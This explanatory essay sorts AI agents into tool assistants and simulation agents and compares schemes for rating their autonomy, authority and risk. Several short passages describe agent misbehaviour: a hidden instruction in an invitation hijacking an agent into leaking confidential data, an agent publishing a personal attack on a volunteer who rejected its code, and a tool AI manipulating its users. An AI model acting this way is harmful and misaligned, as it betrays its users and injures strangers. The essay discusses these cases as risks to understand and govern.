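# Tool assistants and simulation agents: two kinds of AI agent and the risks of each

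## What an AI agent is and the two kinds people distinguish

An AI agent is a computer system that takes several steps towards a goal, or keeps up a role over time, whereas a simple chatbot gives one reply and stops. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. Some write software, sort email, book restaurant tables and handle customer complaints. Others imitate people. A companion app offers an artificial friend, and researchers build copies of survey respondents that answer questions as those respondents would. Coding is the largest use so far, at least at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on almost a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and nearly half were software engineering.

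People often sort AI agents by purpose, as the journalist James O'Donnell has done. A tool assistant is built to complete tasks for a user, while a simulation agent is built to behave as a person would. That person may be a real individual, a type (such as a retired teacher in Ohio) or an invented character. A simulation agent modelled on a specific real person is called a replica. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. It also lists "companion" among the roles an assistant may fill, so the two kinds can overlap.

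The division matters because each kind of agent raises different worries. People fear that assistants will do something nobody asked for, while their fears about simulation agents are of deception and of users who cannot give up an artificial friend. Researchers disagree about whether the worries divide this way. Some would sort agents by how much they are allowed to do without a human, and others hold that an assistant is also a character the model plays.

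### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own generates text from text. It cannot open a file or send a message. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software, often called a harness, that carries out actions and returns the results to the model.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic concedes. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the label applied to everything from systems that answer one prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, offers a usable test. An agent takes in observations, keeps track of the current state, decides, acts, and uses the outcome to decide what to do next. That closed loop rules out both a single call to a model and a fixed script. A program that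 emails a meeting reminder every Monday is not an agent on this test, because it will send the reminder even when someone has cancelled the meeting.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at the AI company OpenAI, describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's introductory file. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. It contains general instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, the agent's permissions, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. In this example, the model will probably start with a call to print the file's contents. The harness, not the model, runs the command,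 adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Now that the prompt includes the file's contents, the model can produce an edit as its next tool call. The harness applies the edit, appends the result, and queries the model again.

The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. According to Bolin, a single request can involve hundreds of calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a loop can end because the budget runs out before the agent reaches the goal.

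The pattern is older than Codex. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) traces it to a method called ReAct, in which the model writes out some reasoning, then an action, and then receives an observation of the result. If the observation contains an error, the model can try something else in the next round. This ability to recover from a wrong first attempt is a large part of why agents manage tasks that a model can't complete in a single reply.

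### How a model comes to play a person

A simulation agent needs a persona, which is the description or character that the model is to speak and act as. Giving an agent a persona is easily confused with personalisation. Mitchell and colleagues define personalisation as using a user's data to produce content for that user, and personification as designing an agent to resemble a specific person or group. An assistant that remembers its user's vegetarian diet when it books a table is personalised but not personified, because it does not pretend to be a vegetarian.

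The easiest way to give an agent a persona is to write it into the prompt. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes the prompts used in its research. One lists only sex, age, education and income. For another, a language model turned the demographic facts into a description of 120 to 150 words that begins "Your name is ..." and adds a personality, hobbies, a family situation and a most memorable experience. The longer version reads much more like a person, but the model made up the added details, so they provide no further information about any real person.

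Simulation agents can be built from real people's data instead of invented details. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their life stories to their views of current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the participants also filled in long surveys. To question a replica of a participant, the researchers wrote a prompt containing the person's transcript, survey responses or both, with an instruction to imitate that person. They also built simpler replicas from demographic facts alone or from a paragraph that each participant had written about themselves.

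Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the model's internal numbers using a set of examples. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins, compares it with prompting. Training can make a model keep to its persona more faithfully, but it takes a great deal of computing, carries over poorly from one persona to another, and may damage the model's general abilities. The paper's own system uses prompts because they can create a persona on the spot. Park and colleagues also tried training, and their design shows that it doesn't require a separate model for each person. They trained an openly available model on the self-reports and answers of some participants and tested it on others. The model could learn from this how to get from a self-report to an answer, but the prompt still had to supply the information about each individual.

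The same researchers used Claude Opus 5.5, a general commercial model, for their main, prompted replicas. With a different prompt and a set of tools, that model will do office work. The two kinds of agent can therefore use the same language model, and they differ in what surrounds it and in what their builders count as success.

### One invitation, two yardsticks

Suppose a colleague emails Ines an invitation to a leaving dinner on Thursday at seven. Ines forwards it to a tool assistant and writes "reply to this invitation". The model's first output is a call to the calendar, which shows that Thursday evening is free. Its next output is a call to the mail program with a short acceptance. The mail program confirms that the message was sent, and the assistant tells Ines that she is expected at seven. (A more careful design would have asked her first, since she may be free but not want to go.)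 We judge the assistant by whether a reply reached the right colleague with the right date, and whether it commits Ines to something she can and wants to do. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) states more generally that in digital work, the end-to-end outcome defines success, rather than plausibility.

A replica of Ines can be given the same invitation and the same words. Its prompt holds a long interview with her and a few hundred of her old messages. The replica writes a two-line refusal with a joke about her bedtime, because Ines dislikes large dinners and usually says so. The reply does not have to be sent. To judge the replica, one asks Ines to write her own reply without seeing the replica's, and compares the two. The replica's fidelity is how closely they match. Park and colleagues score their replicas this way, using survey answers that they kept out of the prompt. They also asked participants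 the same questions again two weeks later, because people do not always answer the same way. Ines might accept the dinner on a good day, so even a good replica cannot be expected to match any one reply perfectly.

The same response can score well as assistance and badly as imitation. Suppose Ines tends to leave invitations unanswered for a week. A prompt, courteous acceptance would be good work from an assistant but would fail as an imitation of her. The faithful output would be silence, which is not useful from an assistant. This becomes a problem when a system has to meet both standards at once, as a replica of Ines does if she also lets it send mail in her name.

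### Older meanings of "tool" and "agent"

Both words carry meanings from earlier debates, and the older meaning of "tool" is nearly the opposite of the current one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, partly for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post on the dispute, quotes his definitions. Both systems calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity, but a tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves a human to decide whether to drive it. The forum post gives the example of a request to prevent human suffering that yields two plans, to cure all diseases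 and to kill everyone. If the system is a tool, a person can read both plans before anything happens.

Critics doubted that the distinction mattered much for safety, because both designs do the same calculation and advice affects the world through the people who follow it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that a system that only answers questions might still manipulate its users into asking easy ones, and that people can misuse even a safe adviser.

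Engineers now use "tool" to mean software through which an agent acts, such as a search engine, a calendar or a mail program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses the word this way. A tool assistant is therefore an agent by Karnofsky's definition when it sends the reply to Ines's colleague. It is closest to his "tool" when it drafts the reply and leaves Ines to send it.

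The word "agent" has two meanings here. In agent-based modelling, an agent is a simulated individual. In a model of infectious disease, for example, thousands of agents move through an artificial town according to rules, and the modeller watches how an infection spreads. These agents affect nothing outside the simulation. Von Csefalvay (2025), the disease modeller who wrote *Between the motion and the act*, had used the word for years before the current wave of products. AI engineers took their meaning from the 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Russell told Scientific American that AI researchers have for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, and allows a small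 degree of agency even to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

Simulation agents draw on both traditions. The survey replicas of Park and colleagues answer fixed questions and change nothing in the world, so they are agents mainly in the modeller's sense and would probably not pass the closed-loop test. A companion that talks to someone for months does have a loop, since each reply is an action and the user's next message is the feedback. Von Csefalvay thinks simulating and acting are points on one spectrum, and he would like to connect them by sending findings from simulated populations directly to agents that act on them.

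### Autonomy, authority, dependence and misuse

*Autonomy* is the extent to which an agent chooses and takes steps without a human instructing each one. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, where the passenger names a destination and the car decides when to turn, change lanes or brake suddenly. They count autonomy among a system's capacities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a level the designer chooses, which seems a more useful way to think about products. A very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch that off, so the same system can run with quite different degrees of autonomy for different users.

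*Authority* is what an agent is permitted and able to do, such as spending money, sending messages or changing files. An assistant that can read a mailbox and write drafts has less authority than one that can also send them, even if both work unsupervised. The Knight essay calls something close to this "agency" and distinguishes it from autonomy, since an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision and still be able to do almost nothing. Bolin explains that Codex defines an agent's authority through a list of folders it may write to, limits on network access, and rules on when to ask the user. Those limits cover only the built-in command tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own, so one agent's authority may depend on several parties. An opinion article in Undark (2026) argues that every grant of authority should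 be traceable to a person who can answer for it.

*Dependence* is reliance on an agent that weakens a person's skill, judgement or other relationships, or makes the agent's loss harmful. For example, a person is dependent if they have let an assistant write every awkward email for a year and then cannot write one to a landlord when the service is down. Frequent use alone is not dependence. Gabriel and colleagues worry about material dependence and emotional entanglement, and this definition covers both.

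*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an agent to harm others. A swindler misuses an agent by having it write to a pensioner in the style of her grandson and ask for money. An assistant that accepts the wrong invitation has only made a mistake. People can also misuse agents they don't own. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs someone else's agent to hand over confidential information. This is possible because the loop adds whatever a tool returns to the prompt, so the text of an invitation, including any instruction a stranger has hidden in it, reaches the model along with Ines's request.

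## The view that agents divide by purpose

*AI can now create a replica of your personality* (O'Donnell, 2024), an article in MIT Technology Review, divided agents by purpose. It reported on replicas that researchers had made of about a thousand Americans, which the researchers called simulation agents. O'Donnell contrasted these with the "tool-based agents" that leading AI companies were working on, which do things for a user, such as entering data or retrieving stored information, and might "someday" book travel. That soon became possible with Operator, which works a web browser for its user. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and called it the company's first agent, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. A November 2025 report found that 35 percent of surveyed businesses had deployed agents, according to MIT News' *Q&A* (2026).

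O'Donnell also wrote that tool-based agents do things for people and do not converse with them. That is out of date, since assistants now regularly discuss their work with users, but his contrast between doing a task and resembling a person is still more accurate. He called the two kinds only "slightly different". The economist John Horton told him that research on simulation agents would probably make agents stronger overall. Joon Sung Park, who led the replica study, looked forward to small copies of people that make the decisions those people would have made. A copy that makes its owner's decisions is close to an assistant, so the two kinds may merge.

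Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, make a similar distinction: "personalized agents are tools customized for you; personal agents replicate you". The assistant that remembers its user's vegetarian diet is therefore a personalized agent. This distinction is narrower than O'Donnell's because it leaves out invented characters and simulated types of people, but both separate tools from simulations.

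### The argument from purpose to harm

Neither O'Donnell nor Wellyanto and colleagues explain at length why dividing agents by purpose should help anyone think about risk. The best argument is that an agent's purpose sets its standard of success, which determines what counts as failure and, in turn, who gets hurt.

The two replies to Ines's dinner invitation illustrate the first step, which also applies to imitations of whole groups. If many of a town's real voters are wrong about the election date, some of a sociologist's simulated voters should be too.

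The standard of success in turn determines what counts as a failure. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in 2022. A tribunal later held the airline to the offer. The offer was plainly an error for an agent that serves customers. But in a simulation built to study how ticket clerks treat bereaved people, a simulated clerk who bent the rules out of pity might be the most realistic one in the sample.

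Much of the view's appeal comes from its last step, from failure to the person harmed. When an assistant makes a mistake, the harm usually falls on its user, the organisation that runs it, or someone affected by its action. A replica can also harm the person it represents, who may never have used the system. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes an imaginary psychiatric patient, Diego, whose clinic builds a model of his mind from therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. The staff test treatments on the model before trying them on him. If Diego says that involving his family would be harmful and the model predicts that it would help, his therapist has to decide which to believe. A booking assistant can wrong someone in this way only if it also makes claims about what a person thinks or wants.

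| | Tool assistant | Simulation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To complete tasks for a user | To behave as a person would |
| Data needed | The request, access to accounts and files, and often the user's preferences | A description of a character, or records of real people such as interviews, surveys and messages |
| Standard of success | The user gets the right result | The behaviour matches the person or group, or is believable if there is no original |
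| Typical failure | A wrong or unwanted action | Behaviour that is out of character, or too similar from one simulated person to the next |
| Person harmed | The user, the organisation responsible, or someone affected by the action | The person represented, someone who relies on the imitation, or a user who becomes attached to it |

The row on data separates the two kinds of agent least well. The same ten years of private messages could give a replica its style and an assistant its knowledge of a user's habits. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to personal message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was made on behalf of the user's correspondents, who had never agreed to it. They are exposed whether the agent books their friend's dinner or imitates him, so the risk comes from the data and not from the kind of agent.

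The row on harm also needs qualification. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* recounts how an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library, and then published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who had rejected it. Shambaugh had not asked the agent for anything, so assistants can also harm strangers. Some harm also comes from agents that work well. O'Donnell worried that people would build agents that imitate others and say or authorise things those others never intended, and more accurate imitation would make this worse. The argument from failure to harm covers accidents but applies much less to misuse, where the agent may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

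### Smallville

Much of the current work on simulation agents goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which filled a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters. Game designers had wanted believable characters for decades, but had mostly written their behaviour by hand, rule by rule. For Smallville, the researchers wrote one paragraph about each resident and had a language model produce the resident's behaviour. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague.

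A paragraph is enough for a short conversation, but a character who lives through several days has to remember them. The system therefore keeps a memory stream for each resident, which is a list of everything the character has observed or done, written in ordinary sentences. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program scores each memory and passes on only the highest-scoring ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

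Recency starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 0.995 for each hour of game time since it last retrieved the memory, so after a full day it is about 0.89. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10; tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, so that none outweighs the others just because its scale is larger.

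Memory alone produced rather shallow characters. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The researchers then added a step they call reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model receives the latest 100 memories and suggests questions that those memories could answer. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, the model draws conclusions from them, and the program stores the conclusions as new memories. One conclusion was that Klaus cares about research. With reflections available, he chose Maria, who also does research.

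The third component is planning. Without it, Klaus ate lunch three times, at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was plausible each time. To plan a day, the model outlines it in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. As the day goes on, it compares new observations with the plan and determines whether the character should react. This is a closed loop of observation and action, so Smallville's residents are agents in the engineer's sense as well as the modeller's, although their actions change nothing outside the town.

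The researchers gave one resident, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the news spread to twelve others, and five of them turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited a conflicting commitment and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go, much as people might.

To measure believability, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank answers that each character gave in an interview. The complete system ranked first, and removing reflection, planning or memory made the results worse. It also beat crowdworkers who had watched a character's life and answered in its place, though Park and colleagues warn that these workers do not represent the best that people could do. Believability is an easier standard than fidelity. There is no real Klaus to compare with, so an invented detail counts against the character only if a judge notices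 it. Some invented details were obvious, such as one resident's claim that her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*.

The characters were also too polite and cooperative, which is better evidence for the division by purpose. Isabella received suggestions for her party that did not suit her at all, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. Over time her interests drifted towards those of her guests. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause was instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model good at following requests. Taking up a user's suggestions is useful in an assistant, but it made Isabella a worse character. If Park and colleagues are right, training the model to be an assistant made it measurably worse at simulating people.

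### Four sorts of simulation agent

Isabella only had to be believable, but other simulation agents have to match something real, and what that is depends on whom they represent.

*Simulated research subjects* stand in for a population. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that such a population has to be as varied as the real one, but that language models tend to play an "average persona". In one comparison, GPT-4 and human players of a number-choosing game favoured the same few numbers, but the model chose the less popular ones much less often than people did. A simulation can therefore get the average answer right but the spread around it wrong. Variety matters because some social patterns cannot arise without it. Suppose one voter prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to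 C, and C to A, a cycle that three copies of the average voter could not produce.

Other patterns can appear even when the simulated people are much alike. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in a classic model that neighbourhoods can become segregated even when every resident has identical preferences. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to check variety as closely as their question requires. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, most compared the simulation with real data, but fewer than half examined variance, and most of those that did found less of it than among people. When a simulated population fails, it first undermines the research claim based on it. Real people are harmed if someone acts on that claim, or if, as Bonagiri and colleagues fear, officials consult a simulated public instead of the real one.

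*Invented characters and companions* are not based on real people, so they cannot misrepresent anyone. Examples include Smallville's residents and an artificial friend with a made-up name and history. The user can see whether the character is consistent and good company.

*Replicas of the living* have an original who can object. Such replicas are older than language models. MIT Technology Review's *Your Virtual Clone* (2007) describes MyCyberTwin, an Australian service that let people train a program to chat with their friends while they were away. The magazine thought nobody would be fooled. Wellyanto and colleagues now test whether a replica can fool its subject's own friends, which is a very demanding test. Replicas have also become easier to make. Hassaan Raza, who runs the digital-twin company Tavus, told O'Donnell that copying a personality from emails and similar records usually takes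 a lot of data, and that the two-hour interviews suggested a shorter way. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both Smallville and the later replicas, was more cautious, telling Scientific American in *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that an interview of that length doesn't come close to capturing a whole person.

*Replicas of the dead* imitate people who can no longer object or correct them. The journalist James Vlahos recorded everything he could from his father, who had terminal lung cancer, and turned the recordings into a "Dadbot". His company, HereAfter AI, now builds "legacy avatars" from recorded interviews, as the World Economic Forum (2021) reported. The interviews have to be recorded while the person is alive, so a replica of a living person may become a replica of a dead one without any change to its software. Jee (2022), in *Technology that lets us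 speak to our dead relatives has arrived*, talked to replicas of her own parents, who did not know about the conversation, and heard stories from their youth that were new to her. She could ask her parents whether the stories were true, but a bereaved daughter would have to judge by whether they sounded like her father, which is a test of believability rather than fidelity.

### A companion that imitates nobody

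Companions are hard to classify under this view. A companion with an invented personality doesn't copy anyone, and people use it for company, advice or comfort, which seems to be a service to a user. It could arguably be called a tool assistant whose task is to relieve loneliness. But Bonagiri and colleagues, in their comparison of systems, put companion chatbots in a separate row from both assistants and social simulations.

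If "purpose" means the ultimate benefit, every simulation agent counts as an assistant, and purpose no longer separates the two kinds. Survey replicas help researchers, and Dadbot helps a grieving family. Sample's *AI researchers build 'future self' chatbot to inspire wise life choices* describes a chatbot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that plays an older version of its user to encourage wiser choices about things like food and pensions. All of these agents help people by imitating someone.

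The view works better if purpose means what the agent itself has to achieve for the product to work. One can then ask what the agent would still do if it didn't resemble a person. A booking assistant would still book the table without its friendly name. The future-self chatbot could still recommend saving for a pension, but without the older self it would be an ordinary advice program. A companion needs a character to be a companion, so it belongs with the simulation agents. John Lin belongs there too, although neither imitates a particular person.

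This saves the classification but requires dropping part of the argument about harm. A companion represents no real person, so the harms of misrepresentation do not arise. Those harms arise only with replicas and with simulated groups that stand for real ones. The person most at risk from a companion is its user, as with an assistant. A companion's standard of success can also conflict with its user's interests. Park and colleagues worried that people would become attached to generative agents, and they wanted developers to prevent an agent from returning a confession of love, even though a believable character would return it in many stories.

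### One model, two purposes

The same language model often serves both purposes, which seems to undermine classification by purpose more directly. Park and colleagues ran Smallville on a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, so there is no sensible answer to which kind of agent that model was.

Defenders of the view can accept this, because purpose belongs to the deployment, not the model. A deployment is a model together with its instructions, data, tools and setting, and the same model can be part of thousands of them. Bonagiri and colleagues reason similarly about digital twins. They call the boundary "functional rather than terminological", meaning that it depends largely on how a system is used and not at all on what the vendor calls it. Their example of Diego shows why the use matters. If an insurer takes over the clinic's model of him to estimate whether he will keep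 to his treatment, the software may be identical, but Diego now faces a different risk. They would require a new justification, a new review and his renewed consent before that use.

I think the reply is right, but it means that someone has to examine each use, since a company that releases a general model can't know everything its customers will build. And if instruction tuning is what made Isabella so agreeable, the model isn't quite neutral between the purposes, because training it for office work makes some characters harder for it to play.

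A deployment can also change while its purpose stays the same. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a designer called Maya, whose replica at first drafts replies for her to read. Later it attends meetings in her place, where it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Its purpose is still to stand in for Maya, but it is now allowed to do more before she sees what it has done.

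## The view that autonomy and authority matter more than purpose

Maya's replica became more dangerous to her when it moved from drafts to meetings, although its purpose stayed the same. Cases like this lead some researchers to sort agents by what they can do unsupervised. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that carries out trades worth millions. Both exist to manage someone's money, but if the first makes a mistake, a person has a chance to notice before any money moves.

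Another argument for this view is that a company can add an approval step or take away a tool more easily than it can change what its product is for. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats these as separate controls. An outsider can also check how often an agent stops to ask, whereas a product's purpose depends partly on what the vendor claims. Users would also benefit from knowing how far an agent will go. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know this.

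### From printing text to running new code

Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much the model determines what a program does. At the lowest of their five levels, the *simple processor*, the program displays whatever text the model produces. If Ines asks about her dinner invitation, she gets a suggested reply that she can copy or ignore. In a *router*, the model's output selects one of several paths the developers have laid out, such as sending invitations to the calendar program or complaints to a member of staff. In a *tool call*, the model has more control because it picks a function and fills in details such as the recipient and date.

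A *multi-step agent* also determines whether to take another step. It can check the calendar, write to Ines's colleague, read the answer and write again. Codex runs this loop. The *fully autonomous agent* is at the top. Its model writes new code and the system executes it, so the developers no longer even determine which actions are possible.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that risks to people grow as people cede more control to agents. To support this, they collected statements about the benefits and harms of agents from surveys, case studies and news articles, grouped them under fourteen values, and considered how more autonomy would affect each value. They expect privacy, safety and security to get worse. Efficiency could improve or worsen, because a more autonomous agent can do more work but can also leave its user with a longer chain of errors to sort out.

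Errors become riskier as agents gain autonomy. A false statement from a simple processor misleads whoever reads it. The same error in a tool call can select the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent the wrong result becomes the starting point for the next step. Mitchell and colleagues object most to the top level for security reasons. On the lower four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code might open a breach that nobody foresaw. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

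The argument relies on plausible mechanisms and examples, without a count of how often agents at each level cause harm. It gives good reason to think that risk rises with autonomy but doesn't establish how steeply. The top level, full autonomy, is also hard to apply because the scale compares the model's control with the developer's and leaves out whether the user is watching. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which fits the description even when a user approves every command. Elsewhere the paper restricts the term to code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt an agent confined to one folder.

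### Levels by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names each of its five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, the essay uses the same model, tools and request at every level. In the request, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user clicks a button.
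2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's advice, for example on which areas to explore. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It might request a password, or propose a format for the final report and wait for a yes.
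5. **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch.

A higher level of autonomy doesn't always mean a proportionately higher risk. The essay compares an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single approval first, and concludes that their risks are similar if the user simply grants it. It also raises the concern that approvers will stop reading what they approve, which would make them little more than observers.

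A more serious problem is that the essay's proposed test of autonomy also measures competence, which the essay is meant to keep separate. Testers would first run an agent alone, then add more and more human help until it reached a chosen success rate. The least help it needed would determine its level of autonomy. An incompetent agent that worked all night without consulting anyone would fail the first round and receive a low level, even though someone should be watching it.

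### Measuring what an agent can affect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. They adapt the scale for *autonomy* from the one for self-driving cars. *Efficacy* is an agent's ability to affect its environment. *Goal complexity* runs from agents with a single direct aim, through agents whose goals require balancing many subgoals, to agents that generate their own goals. *Generality* runs from one specific task to everything people can do with their minds.

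Efficacy is the closest of the four to authority. It combines the agent's impact within its environment (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through people. If we number the three options in each list from 1 to 3, the published grid amounts to:

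efficacy = impact + environment − 1

An agent that can only observe scores 0. A constrained agent in the physical world scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as an intermediate agent that works through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend these numbers as a rough guide for use before deployment.

Their examples show why autonomy is not enough by itself. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets a 3 for autonomy, as does Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it has tools. But AlphaGo gets only a 1 for efficacy because it can change nothing except the game, whereas Claude gets a 3. A driverless Waymo taxi gets a 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but a 2 for generality because it only drives.

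For use inside companies, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, distinguish agents along four axes:

- the agent's main function and task domain
- its degree of autonomy, including how people supervise it
- the environment it operates in
- its authority to act and the systems it can reach

The first axis is close to purpose, so ARC keeps part of the older classification. It uses the axes to identify seven types of agent, which include coding assistants, decision-support systems and agents that make purchases, but not companions or replicas.

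A company then scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve properties, such as the reversibility of its actions, its memory and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does observer-level autonomy. This prevents one serious danger from disappearing into an average. For example, a typical decision-support system only gives advice and averages 1.42, but ARC rates it high-risk because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. (The rules also send any agent with an average of at least 1.5 to the medium tier. That never makes a difference, because such an agent must have at least one score of 2, which is enough for the medium tier anyway.)

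The result depends a good deal on who does the scoring, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, full authority to execute transactions scores a 3 in their rubric, yet they give one of their own examples, an agent that executes purchases and payments, a 1 for authority and put it in the medium tier.

### Autonomy without authority, and authority without autonomy

Bonagiri and colleagues describe digital twins along five axes, but treat an agent's power to act as a product of only two, authority and autonomy. A low-authority twin can only make suggestions. A medium-authority twin can do limited tasks such as booking appointments, and a high-authority twin can use accounts, spend money or commit someone to a decision. A low-autonomy twin waits for a request, while a high-autonomy twin can detect a problem, form a goal and carry out a plan with little prompting.

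| | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Gives suggestions on request | Dormant delegated power |
| **High autonomy** | Proactive recommender or simulator | Strong proxy agent |

If Maya's replica monitors her calendar and warns her, unasked, that she has taken on too much, it is a proactive recommender. It may annoy her or influence her choices, but it cannot cancel a meeting. If it can sign contracts in her name but does nothing until someone tells it to, it has dormant delegated power. It would look safe if judged only by its autonomy, but anyone who gets Maya's password can use all of that power immediately. If the replica has both high autonomy and high authority, it might accept a client's deadline while Maya is asleep, and the client may not know whose promise it is.

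A single scale cannot separate the annoying adviser from the dormant signatory, and the two need different precautions. Maya might want to limit when the adviser interrupts her, but she needs tight control over who can instruct the signatory and what it can sign.

### Four systems on the scales

Four example systems help to compare the schemes. A form-filling assistant completes a parking-permit application and asks for approval before submitting it to the council's website. A coding agent works overnight on a company's live website and contacts the staff only if it gets stuck. A companion acts as a text-only friend with a long memory. A survey replica answers a researcher's questions based on an interview with one person. The definitions suggest roughly these placements, although another rater might move some by a level.

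| | Form-filling assistant | Coding agent | Companion | Survey replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Fully autonomous agent | Simple processor | Simple processor |
| User's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Approver | Approver | Operator | Operator |
| Autonomy and efficacy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
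| Risk tier in Liu and colleagues | High (reaches an outside website) | High (can change a live service) | High (long-term memory) | Medium, or high if the interview contains regulated data |
| Autonomy and authority in Bonagiri and colleagues | Low and medium | High and high | Low and low | Low and low |

The scales rank the risk of unwanted actions well. The coding agent comes first or joint first in every row, which is right because a bad command could take the website down before anyone wakes up. If the form-filling assistant enters the wrong house number, the user can correct it before submission. The two systems differ in authority but not in the user's role, which is approver in both cases. An agent's authority is also a good guide to how much damage a stranger could do by taking control of it.

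ARC puts at least three of the four systems in its top tier for different reasons, so a company would learn more from the individual scores than from the tier.

The companion is the hardest agent to classify. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* assumes that the user has a task, so the term "operator" fits poorly for someone chatting with an artificial friend. ARC rates the companion as high-risk because it remembers so much, but none of the twelve properties measures how attached its user has become. Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions of what makes a system an agent include consistency of memory, context and intent over time. A companion could score highly on that dimension with hardly any autonomy.

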